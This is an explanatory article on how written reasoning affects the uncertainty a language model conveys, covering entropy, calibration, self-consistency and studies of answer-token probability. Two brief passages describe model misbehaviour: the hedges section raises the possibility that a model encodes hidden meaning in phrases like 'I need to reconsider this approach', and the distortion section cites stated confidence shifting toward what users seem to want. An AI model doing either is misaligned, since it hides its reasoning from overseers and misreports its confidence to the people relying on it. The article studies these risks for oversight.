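# How Reasoning in Words Changes What a Language Model Conveys About Its Uncertainty

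## What is a model's uncertainty, and where can it show?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word that could come next. Software then picks one word, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. The most capable models also use this loop to reason, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Each time the software picks a word in the trace, it replaces the probabilities for all the possible words with a single word. This is called discretization.

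A model's doubt about an answer starts out in its probabilities, but a reader sees only its words. The model's internal states may contain doubt that its text does not express, and a reader may infer more or less doubt than the text warrants. This matters to overseers, the people and monitoring systems that must decide how far to trust the model's output.

### From a probability distribution to a word

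Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) puts the vocabulary of the image-and-text models it studies at hundreds of thousands of tokens. As a model processes a passage, each layer produces a vector (a long list of numbers) called a hidden state at every token position. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the final position to compute the next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1.

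Suppose the passage so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and "Sydney" and "Melbourne" 0.25 each. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, using the formula H = −Σ p log₂ p, which gives a result in bits (natural logarithms give nats). Here the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 1, the entropy would be 0, and three equally likely cities would give 1.58 bits.

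Systems commonly pick the token by one of two rules. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, so every run continues with "Canberra". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about half the runs continue with a wrong city. Many systems add a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. Either rule adds a single token to the input, and "Canberra" is the same token whether its probability was 0.5 or 0.99.

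Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the token sequence after k steps, M is the model together with the picking rule, and ⊕ puts the new token on the end. They compare this to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard who loses their memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board before each reset, so that only the words on the board carry over. Real systems do store earlier hidden states in a key-value cache, but this only saves time, because the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. Each step therefore adds only the chosen token to the sequence, with no separate record of the spread of probabilities it was picked from. A later step may be able to rebuild some of that spread, because the same tokens produce the same hidden states.

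A wide spread of possible answers does not always mean doubt about the facts. If a model is equally likely to answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", the entropy is 1.58 bits over wordings but zero over meanings. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses these three phrasings to argue that uncertainty should depend on meaning when correctness does.

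Doubt about meaning also has more than one source. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when the question is ambiguous or the outcome is random, and epistemic when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The standard way to separate the two is to compare many versions of a model and count their disagreement as epistemic. But a deployed model is a single version. Lin and colleagues point out that the disagreement is then zero, so the method labels all the uncertainty aleatoric, even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

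### Reasoning in text and in continuous states

Language models can also reason without text. In continuous reasoning, also called latent reasoning, the model passes intermediate steps from one stage to the next as vectors, without choosing tokens for them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) survey these designs in *Reasoning Beyond Language* and give as one motive their view that forcing reasoning into a fixed vocabulary inevitably loses information.

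A soft token is an average of the token embeddings (the input vectors that stand for tokens), weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. A system with fed-back hidden states, such as Coconut, uses the last hidden state of one step as the input to the next. A model with recurrent depth runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Supporters hope that such designs allow superposition, in which one internal state carries several candidate next steps at once. But nobody can read the steps, and a model that reasons this way has no written trace in which to express doubt.

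### Five places where uncertainty can show

The answer-token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its final answer, given everything before them, including the trace. For an answer of several tokens, Welch and colleagues multiply the token probabilities, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. This gives long answers low scores just because they are long. A common correction is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is about 1.18 here. Lower perplexity means higher confidence.

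To measure agreement across samples, one runs the model, say, ten times with sampling and finds the fraction of runs that reach the most common answer. If seven end in "Canberra", the agreement is 0.7. This method doesn't use the model's probabilities, but it takes ten runs instead of one. Each run produces its own trace, so agreement reflects uncertainty that leads to different reasoning, unlike answer-token probability, which is conditioned on a single trace.

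Stated confidence is a number or phrase in which the model reports how sure it is, such as "90%" or "fairly confident". It is easy to obtain, but it can change with the wording of the request. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use a single wording, on the assumption that others would give the same result. Welch and colleagues use a variant that combines text and probability. They show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the confidence is 0.75.

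Hedges are words and phrases that signal doubt, such as "maybe", "I think" or "wait". They appear in the trace without prompting, and readers naturally take them at face value, which Levy and colleagues warn could be a mistake. They imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) but adds 10 to each before writing it down and subtracts 10 when reading it back. An observer sees 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the computation still works. Similarly, they argue, a model could use a phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something other than reconsidering. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens, since the argument is only about what is possible.

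Researchers measure internal confidence from the model's hidden states. They collect many answers, label each as right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden states alone. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation to a run. It can detect information about truthfulness that the generated text leaves out, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

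Not everyone has access to these signals. The table compares the access of a user of a chat product, a developer who pays to send requests to a closed model, and a researcher who has the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and can run it directly.

| Signal | User | Developer | Researcher with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | No | Only if the provider returns it | Yes |
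| Agreement across samples | Yes, by asking repeatedly | Yes, for the price of extra runs | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Yes, by asking | Yes | Yes |
| Hedges in the trace | Varies by product, often only a summary | Often only a summary | Yes |
| Internal confidence | No | No | Yes |

The restrictions on the leading closed models affect the trace most. OpenAI does not show developers the raw reasoning but offers a summary on request. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* explains that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, that a different model writes the summaries, and that current models omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it. A "maybe" in such a summary may therefore be the second model's wording. Both companies also have models that reject requests to switch reasoning off, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so outsiders cannot compare these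 models with and without a trace.

Access to answer-token probabilities is also inconsistent. In 2025 Microsoft listed them as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosts. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* describe requests that succeed on GPT-5.4 and fail on its mini version. Many overseers can therefore use only the model's stated confidence and, if they can pay for repeated runs, how often its answers agree.

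### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate measures of how good a confidence signal is. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones.

A model that states 90% confidence in each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Because its stated confidence never varies, it can't be used to tell which four answers are wrong, so the model's discrimination is at chance. If the model stated 60% every time instead, its calibration would be perfect but its discrimination would still be at chance. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same 60% figure to make this point.

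Suppose instead that the model states 92% confidence on its six right answers and 87% on its four wrong ones. Average confidence is still 90% and accuracy is still 60%, but anyone who knows to distrust the lower figure can find every error.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Giving every answer 90% confidence scores 0.5, because every pair ties and a tie counts as half. Giving right answers 92% and wrong answers 87% scores 1.

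AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model could raise all its confidences by the same amount without changing its AUROC. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a model with a perfect AUROC whose confidence never rises above 0.001, which would badly mislead a user who read the numbers literally. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) accepts this limitation and relies on AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement changes only in coarse steps.

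The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The result depends on how the bins are chosen, as Lin and colleagues warn. For the ten answers above, the error is 0.30 if 87% and 92% fall into one bin. If they fall into separate bins, the gaps are 0.87 for the wrong answers and 0.08 for the right ones, and the error is about 0.40, even though the model's answers and confidences are the same.

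An overseer needs calibration to estimate how many errors to expect in a batch of answers, and discrimination to decide which answers to check. When discrimination is weak, filtering out errors also discards many correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with good calibration and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

### Erasure, distortion and exaggeration

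Calibration compares a model's confidence with the truth. Studying how written reasoning affects uncertainty also requires comparing the doubt a model shows with the doubt it has. Yona and colleagues define intrinsic uncertainty by how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again, and linguistic uncertainty as the doubt it expresses in words. They call the expression faithful when the two match. A model can therefore be faithful even when it is wrong, as long as it gives the same wrong answer every time and states it without doubt.

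Suppose a model answers "Canberra" in six runs out of ten and "Sydney" in the other four. Erasure means that no signal of this doubt remains in a given place, such as the text or the hidden states. The text may assert "Canberra" without qualification while a probe still finds the doubt in the hidden states. Hedging can also erase the signal if a model adds "I might be wrong" to every answer, because the phrase then doesn't show which answers are more doubtful, even if it fits the overall error rate.

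A signal is distorted when it is present but tracks something other than the model's uncertainty. For example, a model's stated confidence might rise when the user seems to want a "yes". Lin and colleagues cite evidence that such reports do adapt to what the other party appears to prefer. Distortion is arguably harder to notice than silence, because a confidence number that changes looks informative.

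Exaggeration means showing more doubt than the model has. A model might answer "Canberra" in all ten runs while its traces are full of "wait" and "maybe" and its stated confidence is 60%. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that models sometimes hedge on easy questions.

Models more often show too little doubt than too much. This overconfidence can come from erasure, from distortion, or from a signal that ranks answers well but is too high overall. Lin and colleagues describe models' stated confidence as systematically overconfident, with high, round numbers and fewer hedges than people use.

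## How much uncertainty is lost when one word is drawn from many?

Each time a model draws a token, it discards a measurable amount of information. A trace of 1,000 tokens that averages half a bit of entropy per token loses 500 bits in total. A yes-or-no question has at most 1 bit of uncertainty about its answer, so nearly all of the 500 bits must concern wording or choices between steps that lead to the same conclusion. An overseer mostly cares about the small part that concerns the answer.

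Token entropy is a poor guide to that part. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide the vocabulary into scaffolding (formatting, and connectives such as "wait") and content (everything else). The entropy at any position then splits exactly:

H = H_b(s) + s·H_S + (1 − s)·H_C

Here s is the probability that the next token is scaffolding, H_b(s) is the entropy of the choice between scaffolding and content, and H_S and H_C are the entropies within each group. Suppose a model is equally likely to write the number 12 or a connective, and the connective is equally likely to be "so" or "thus". The entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 bits, although 12 is the only number the model might write. In the models that Papamichalis and Ruane measured, which were trained on math or distilled from another model's outputs, scaffolding drove the entropy at 26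 to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of positions. But in one distilled reasoning model, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats (about 1.2 bits) of information about the next content token, so writing "wait" instead of "so" can change what the model computes next.

### Doubt between traces and doubt within one

To isolate the doubt about the answer, write x for the question, r for a trace and a for an answer. The model produces trace r with probability p(r|x), and then gives answer a with probability p(a|x,r). Summing over every trace it could have written gives its overall probability for the answer:

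p(a|x) = Σ p(r|x) p(a|x,r)

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, argue that this sum captures the relevant uncertainty of a reasoning model, and that a single completion shows only one of the traces behind it. The entropy splits along the same line, with capital letters for quantities that vary from run to run:

H(A|x) = I(A;R|x) + H(A|x,R)

H(A|x) is the entropy of p(a|x), the uncertainty across all runs. H(A|x,R) is the entropy that remains once the trace is fixed, averaged over traces. The difference, I(A;R|x), is the mutual information between trace and answer, which measures how much seeing the trace tells us about the model's answer. Mutual information is never negative, so on average an answer looks at least as certain after a trace as before it, whatever the trace contains, though a particular trace can raise the entropy. Answer-token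 probability depends on the one trace in the input, so it reflects only the uncertainty that remains given that trace.

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, and a model that can approach it by two routes. With probability 0.6 it takes route 1, and then answers A with probability 0.95. With probability 0.4 it takes route 2, and then answers A with probability 0.075. Its overall probability for A is

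p(A) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.57 + 0.03 = 0.60

A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The entropy is 0.29 bits after route 1 and 0.38 after route 2, for a weighted average of 0.33. The other 0.65 bits or so, about two thirds, come from the choice of route. In a single run, the answer looks nearly settled, at 95% for A or 92.5% for B.

### When is the extra confidence earned?

Whether this is a mistake depends on what decided the route. Imagine 1,000 questions of this kind, with A right on 600 and B on the other 400, so the overall probability of 0.60 for A is calibrated. If chance decides the route, the model answers A on the 600 runs that take route 1 and is right 360 times, because A is right on about 60% of any random selection. It answers B on the 400 runs that take route 2 and is right 160 times. Its average confidence is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 92.5% = 94%, but its accuracy is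 52%, lower than the 60% it would get by always answering A.

Now suppose a calculation early in the trace decides the route and sorts the questions well. A is right on 570 of the 600 questions that lead to route 1, but on only 30 of the 400 that lead to route 2. The model shows the same confidence as before, but 570 + 370 = 940 of its answers are right, so the confidence is justified. The table also gives the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given to A and the outcome (1 if A is right, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

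| How the model answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, at 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| By a route that chance decides | 94% | 52% | 0.42 |
| By a route that a relevant calculation decides | 94% | 94% | 0.06 |

Sharpening is therefore legitimate when the reasoning steps compute something that bears on the answer, and spurious when they only settle an arbitrary choice. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) defines a trace's usefulness as its mutual information with the correct answer. I(A;R|x) has the same form but uses the answer the model gives, right or wrong, so it can be high even when the trace carries no information about the correct answer.

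*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proves that further evidence never worsens the best achievable Brier score. The theorem still holds when a model's reasoning path depends on chance, because the best forecast ignores such a trace and stays at 60%.

A mathematical question already determines its answer, so an ideal reasoner would have no doubt to remove. The trace lets the model do calculations that it can't do in a single step, and even a randomly drawn word can start one. For example, a model looking for a factor of 91 may happen to try 7, find that 7 × 13 = 91 and rightly become certain, while another run might try 11 and fail to find a factor.

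Running a model on the same question several times helps show whether its confidence is justified. If a calculation determines which line of reasoning the model follows, a second run will usually follow the same one. If the runs split 60 to 40 between opposite answers, at most 60% of them can be right, so if they all state over 90% confidence, that confidence is too high on average. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the confidence is justified, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

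There is some evidence that trivial word choices can change what a model goes on to do. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, sampled ten responses to each prompt in tests of behaviour such as refusing a request. Depending on the model and the test, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to more than one outcome. In one example, a small open model complied with a request in seven of ten completions after a first sentence beginning "Okay, so I need to", and in four of ten after one beginning "Alright, so I need to". With so few completions, the difference could easily be chance. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) reports that in GPT-3.5, a much older model, a single token could switch the model from low to high confidence in a final answer.

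A fall in entropy along a reasoning trace doesn't show that the model's confidence is justified. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut traces off at several points, prompted the model to answer immediately, and sampled eight continuations from each point. Entropy fell along the trace in much the same way at every level of difficulty, and it ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong.

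### Does the model lose what the text loses?

Feeding back one sampled token discards the alternatives from the text, but not necessarily from the model. The common view of discretization, that this step "immediately discards alternative reasoning possibilities", as *CoTS* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts it, is therefore too strong as a claim about the model.

One argument for the view uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. *KV-PRM* (2026) applies it to the key-value cache. Software decodes the text T from the cache C, so for anything Y that one might want to know,

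I(C;Y) ≥ I(T;Y)

According to *KV-PRM*, the cache generally has strictly more information, because many different hidden states produce the same token.

But the tokens also determine the cache, as Magarshak proves in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026). So the inequality also holds in the other direction, and the two sides are equal for anyone who has the weights and the full text, including the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that different texts almost surely produce different hidden states in standard architectures, so the text can be recovered from the states. They found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models.

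The difference between the model and its reader is therefore what each can compute. Given the tokens "The capital of Australia is", the model can recompute the 0.5 probability it gave "Canberra", which a reader of the finished sentence can't do.

Drawing one word erases only information that never depended on the text. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, study generators that can reread everything written so far but have little or no other memory. An ordinary program can print a large number followed by its prime factors by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A generator with no memory beyond its output, which has to write the number first, has no record of any primes, so it must factor the number, and cryptographers rely on that being hard. Next-token probabilities aren't private like those primes,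 because the model computes them from the text. Still, recomputing can take a lot of computation. Arnon and colleagues show that a generator without private memory can imitate one with k bits of it by growing roughly 2^k-fold.

The model's architecture also limits what it can reuse from earlier positions. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe two channels from one position to the next. Through attention, each layer can read what the layer below it computed at earlier positions. The last layer has no layer above it to read its output, so that output affects later steps only through the chosen token, which carries at most about 17 bits when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) likewise treats the cache as the model's memory and the last layer's output as a summary of the current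 step. *T^2MLR* (2026) points out that early layers also can't directly read the deeper states from the previous position, even though those states are still in memory. If doubt about a step arises only in the deepest layers, the early layers at the next position must work without it or recompute it.

Tirosh and colleagues tested how much a model loses when it passes only the chosen token to the next step. Their model also feeds back up to 1,024 of its most probable next tokens, with their probabilities. On a task that requires applying a series of permutations in order, a two-layer version solved every 12-step sequence, while an ordinary two-layer model performed at chance on them even after eight times as much training. So later steps can make good use of the information that the ordinary model drops. The result is only weak evidence about uncertainty, though, because each sequence has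 one correct result and the gain probably comes from the extra depth of computation that feedback allows.

Kortukov and colleagues provide more direct evidence that hidden states contain a spread of outcomes. They trained probes on middle-layer states at the end of each sentence to predict how likely the model was to end up behaving in a certain way. The predictions were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points on free-form tasks such as refusal, and by 20 to 30 on multiple-choice questions. These predictions are rough and cover only what can happen from that point on. In the worked example, a perfect probe at the end of route 1 would give 0.95 for A, not 0.60. To recover 0.60, the model would have to reconsider the question as it stood before the choice of route.

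### Recovering the spread by sampling again

Repeated sampling recovers the uncertainty that a single trace leaves out. Each run samples its reasoning independently, so the share of runs that end in A approaches 0.60 as the number of runs grows. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method mainly to raise accuracy by taking the most common answer, but also noted that it can be used to estimate uncertainty. *Program-Aided Reasoners (better) Know What They Know* (2023) treats the vote share as an estimate of p(a|x), the answer's probability summed over traces. The number of distinct answers can also indicate uncertainty, as in *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning* (2024).

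This fits the finding by Welch and colleagues that reasoning inflates answer-token probability but not agreement across samples.

Five or ten runs give most of the gain in accuracy, but measuring the spread takes more runs. For a 60/40 split, the standard error of the vote share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is 0.15 for ten runs and 0.05 for a hundred. In about 10% of ten-run samples, A will get fewer than four votes or more than eight. The split also depends on the sampling settings. If a single token decides the route, a temperature of 0.5 changes the split from 60/40 to 69/31.

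Branching off from several points along one trace takes less compute. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) found that the answers from such branches varied less when the original final answer was correct. But each branch shares its opening with the original trace, so a branch that starts after the model has taken route 1 is unlikely to reveal route 2.

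Vote counting also works poorly when answers differ only in wording, such as two programs that implement the same algorithm. Arzhantsev and colleagues avoid this by generating several traces and writing one answer from tokens that many of the traces support. In effect, this raises p(a|x) to a power K and rescales it. With K = 4, a 60/40 split becomes 84/16. The method can improve accuracy, but the output again looks more certain than the model was. A majority vote has the same drawback if the system returns the winning answer without the count.

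Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, propose a similar remedy for numerical estimates. They asked several small commercial models for ranges that would contain the true answer 99% of the time, on questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The ranges contained it about 65% of the time. The researchers hypothesize that each answer reflects only a random slice of the model's distribution, as if that slice were the whole. They prove that, if so, the spread of lower and upper limits over many queries reveals the full range, even when the slice's width is unknown. Their evidence for the hypothesis is that the ranges contained the truth about equally often whatever confidence level they requested.

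### What random draws make possible

Discretization also has a benefit, because drawing words at random lets a model run randomized algorithms. However, continuous designs need fewer steps on problems that split into parallel parts. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) compare written reasoning with two such designs, Coconut and a form of recurrent depth. On arithmetic expressions, for example, a model with recurrent depth reached 99.4% accuracy after four passes, while a written trace of 64 steps reached 82.5%.

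Written reasoning has an advantage over continuous reasoning in approximate counting, such as estimating how many ways of assigning true and false satisfy a logical formula like "(p and q) or (not p and r)". Exact counts are generally out of reach for large formulas, but an algorithm can estimate them from random samples. The estimate should be within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, and the algorithm should run in time polynomial in the size of the input, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can meet these requirements for some problems where continuous reasoning can't, because a written trace can contain many random draws, while continuous steps are deterministic until the model outputs a token.

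The proof assumes that, for some of these problems, no deterministic method is as good as the randomized ones. Many complexity theorists expect the opposite, since they conjecture that randomness never saves more than a polynomial amount of time. The result also doesn't cover continuous designs that add random noise to their vectors, though this noise can cause errors that build up over many steps.

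Xu and Sato's experiments don't depend on the assumption. They trained small models to colour a graph at random so that no two connected points share a colour and every valid colouring is equally likely. The model with written reasoning came closer to an even spread, while the one with recurrent depth put most of its probability on a smaller set of colourings.

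## Why does an answer look more certain after written reasoning?

Most reasoning traces reach a conclusion before the model gives its final answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia at first gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and "Sydney" 0.25. It then writes that Sydney is Australia's largest city and that the largest city is often the capital, so the capital must be Sydney. At the final answer it gives "Sydney" a probability close to 1, because an answer nearly always repeats the conclusion just before it. Someone who knew nothing about Australia could make the same prediction from the text. If the trace had concluded that the capital was Canberra, that answer would have looked just as certain.

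After a reasoning trace, the probability of the answer tokens mostly measures whether the answer fits the trace. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. It can happen even if the trace doesn't contain the answer, since 36 is already a likely number after "three boxes of 12 pencils". In one of their examples, the correct answer is 2 inches, but a model answers "3 inches" with or without reasoning. Its confidence rises as the trace approaches the wrong answer, and ends up higher than when it answers directly.

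This effect undermined a comparison in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had committed in advance to testing token probabilities and stated confidence against whether the answers were correct. But once a trace contained a phrase like "therefore the answer should be: C", the probability of a final "C" was no longer a fair measure of the model's confidence, so they published the comparison only for transparency.

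An answer can also fit the trace just by repeating something in it. *TrAC* (2026) gives an invented example in which the trace ends with "x − 2 = 8", so x is 10, but the model answers 8. The model may still give this wrong answer a high probability because 8 already appears in the trace.

### Ranking answers with and without a trace

Welch and colleagues tested four open-weight models that take images and text: Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, and Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered the same questions directly and after a prompt to think step by step. The questions came from four datasets:

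- OK-VQA has questions about photographs that require outside knowledge.
- MathVista has mathematical problems with figures.
- MMMU-Pro-Vision has expert-level exam questions presented as images.
- Oxford-IIIT Pet asks for the breed of a cat or dog. It serves as a control, because reasoning should help little.

Their main metric is the prediction rejection ratio, which measures discrimination. To compute it, they discard answers in order of confidence, starting with the least confident, and track the error rate among the rest. The ratio is the improvement over random discarding divided by the improvement a perfect ordering would give. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random, and a negative score is worse than random.

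The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each cell shows the value for direct answers, then for prompted reasoning, then for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of the model trained to reason.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Ranking by answer-token probability | Ranking by agreement over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79 / 76 / 77 | 0.71 / 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.53 / 0.26 / 0.22 |
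| OK-VQA | 56 / 52 / 56 | 0.53 / 0.24 / 0.11 | 0.44 / 0.48 / 0.50 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38 / 46 / 57 | 0.45 / 0.12 / 0.36 | 0.11 / 0.43 / 0.46 |
| MathVista | 64 / 70 / 80 | 0.43 / 0.22 / 0.01 | 0.35 / 0.68 / 0.77 |

Prompting models to reason made answer-token probability worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The ranking was even worse for the reasoning-trained version on three of the four datasets. On MathVista, that version was right 80% of the time, but its answer-token probability was almost useless for identifying its wrong answers.

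Agreement held up much better. For all four models, prompted reasoning improved how well agreement ranked answers on three datasets and worsened it on the pet photographs. Welch and colleagues describe agreement as robust, which is fair for tasks that call for reasoning. But on breed recognition, the 8-billion-parameter model had its best accuracy and ranking without a reasoning trace.

Calibration followed a similar pattern. With prompted reasoning, the expected calibration error of answer-token probability rose in 13 of the 16 combinations, but the calibration error of agreement fell in all 16. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, the error of answer-token probability rose from 0.05 to 0.20.

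### What in the trace raises the probability?

The length of the reasoning trace can't explain the general rise in confidence. Welch and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower confidence on every measure, even after controlling for whether the answer was right. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also found lower accuracy and lower stated confidence after longer traces. Length could still raise confidence slightly by giving the model more text to agree with, but this effect may be hidden because harder questions tend to produce longer traces.

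*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaces each trace with one of similar length that the model wrote for a different question, then measures the probability of the original answer again. On average, this probability fell in every model, so it depends on what the trace contains.

Welch and colleagues then looked at how often the trace mentions the final answer. Answers mentioned more often tended to have higher answer-token probability, even among wrong answers. Agreement was almost unrelated to the number of mentions.

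To test whether the mentions cause the rise, they masked every exact occurrence of the predicted answer in the trace, kept the final answer fixed, and recomputed its probability. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows how well answer-token probability then ranked the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers on questions where the trace contained the predicted answer.

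| Dataset | No trace | Full trace | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| MathVista | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer recovered about 94% of the lost ranking quality. Answers there are only one or two words long, so once the trace names the answer, there is little left to predict. On MathVista, masking recovered only about 21%. A mathematical trace can determine the answer without stating it, as in "12 × 3 = [blank]". Masking also damages the calculation, which probably explains why random masking made the ranking worse than chance.

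In a final test, the researchers had the same model reason about and answer each of 200 MathVista problems several times, with all its earlier text still in view. They tracked the log-probability of each answer, which is 0 when the probability is 1. It was clearly below 0 in the first round, then rose to nearly 0 and stayed there. The researchers attribute this to the model's growing commitment to its earlier answer, not to greater accuracy. An overseer who asks a model to "think again" in the same conversation and then reads the token probabilities will therefore see near-certainty almost regardless of the answer.

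### Multiple-choice questions

The effect also appears in models that work only with text. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on MMLU, a benchmark of more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered each question once with only a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose.

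The average probability of an answer rose after reasoning in all seven models, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, because an answer that already has a probability of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05. Even so, the gap between the average probabilities of right and wrong answers narrowed.

The next table gives the expected calibration error. The last two columns cover only questions on which the model chose the same option with and without written reasoning, so its accuracy is the same in both.

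| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning | Same answer, direct | Same answer, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

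Across all questions, the two GPT-4o models became better calibrated, apparently because their accuracy rose closer to their confidence. But on questions where reasoning didn't change the answer, calibration got worse in every model, though only slightly in the GPT-4o models. All seven models are old, and most are small.

In one transcript, a model's reasoning contradicted its answer, yet its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than without that reasoning. The model listed a slow heartbeat as a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and then correctly chose it as the option that is not a symptom. In another transcript, coherent but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong answer with a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% after sound reasoning. Differences between high probabilities may therefore still carry some information, although two examples can't show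 how much.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one option even without a long reasoning trace, so a direct answer may already look too certain. This finding doesn't explain the results above, which mostly compare a model with itself.

### Is the higher confidence deserved?

If reasoning makes a model more accurate, the model should also be more confident afterward. A rise in average confidence is therefore not evidence of a fault, especially since holding the reasoning trace fixed tends to raise confidence anyway.

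Ranking metrics avoid this problem because a uniform rise in confidence doesn't affect them. On MathVista, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 64% to 70% with prompted reasoning, but the ranking score of its answer-token probability fell by half. Confidence also rose for answers that reasoning had changed from right to wrong. Over the course of the trace, confidence grew at nearly the same rate whether the final answer was right or wrong.

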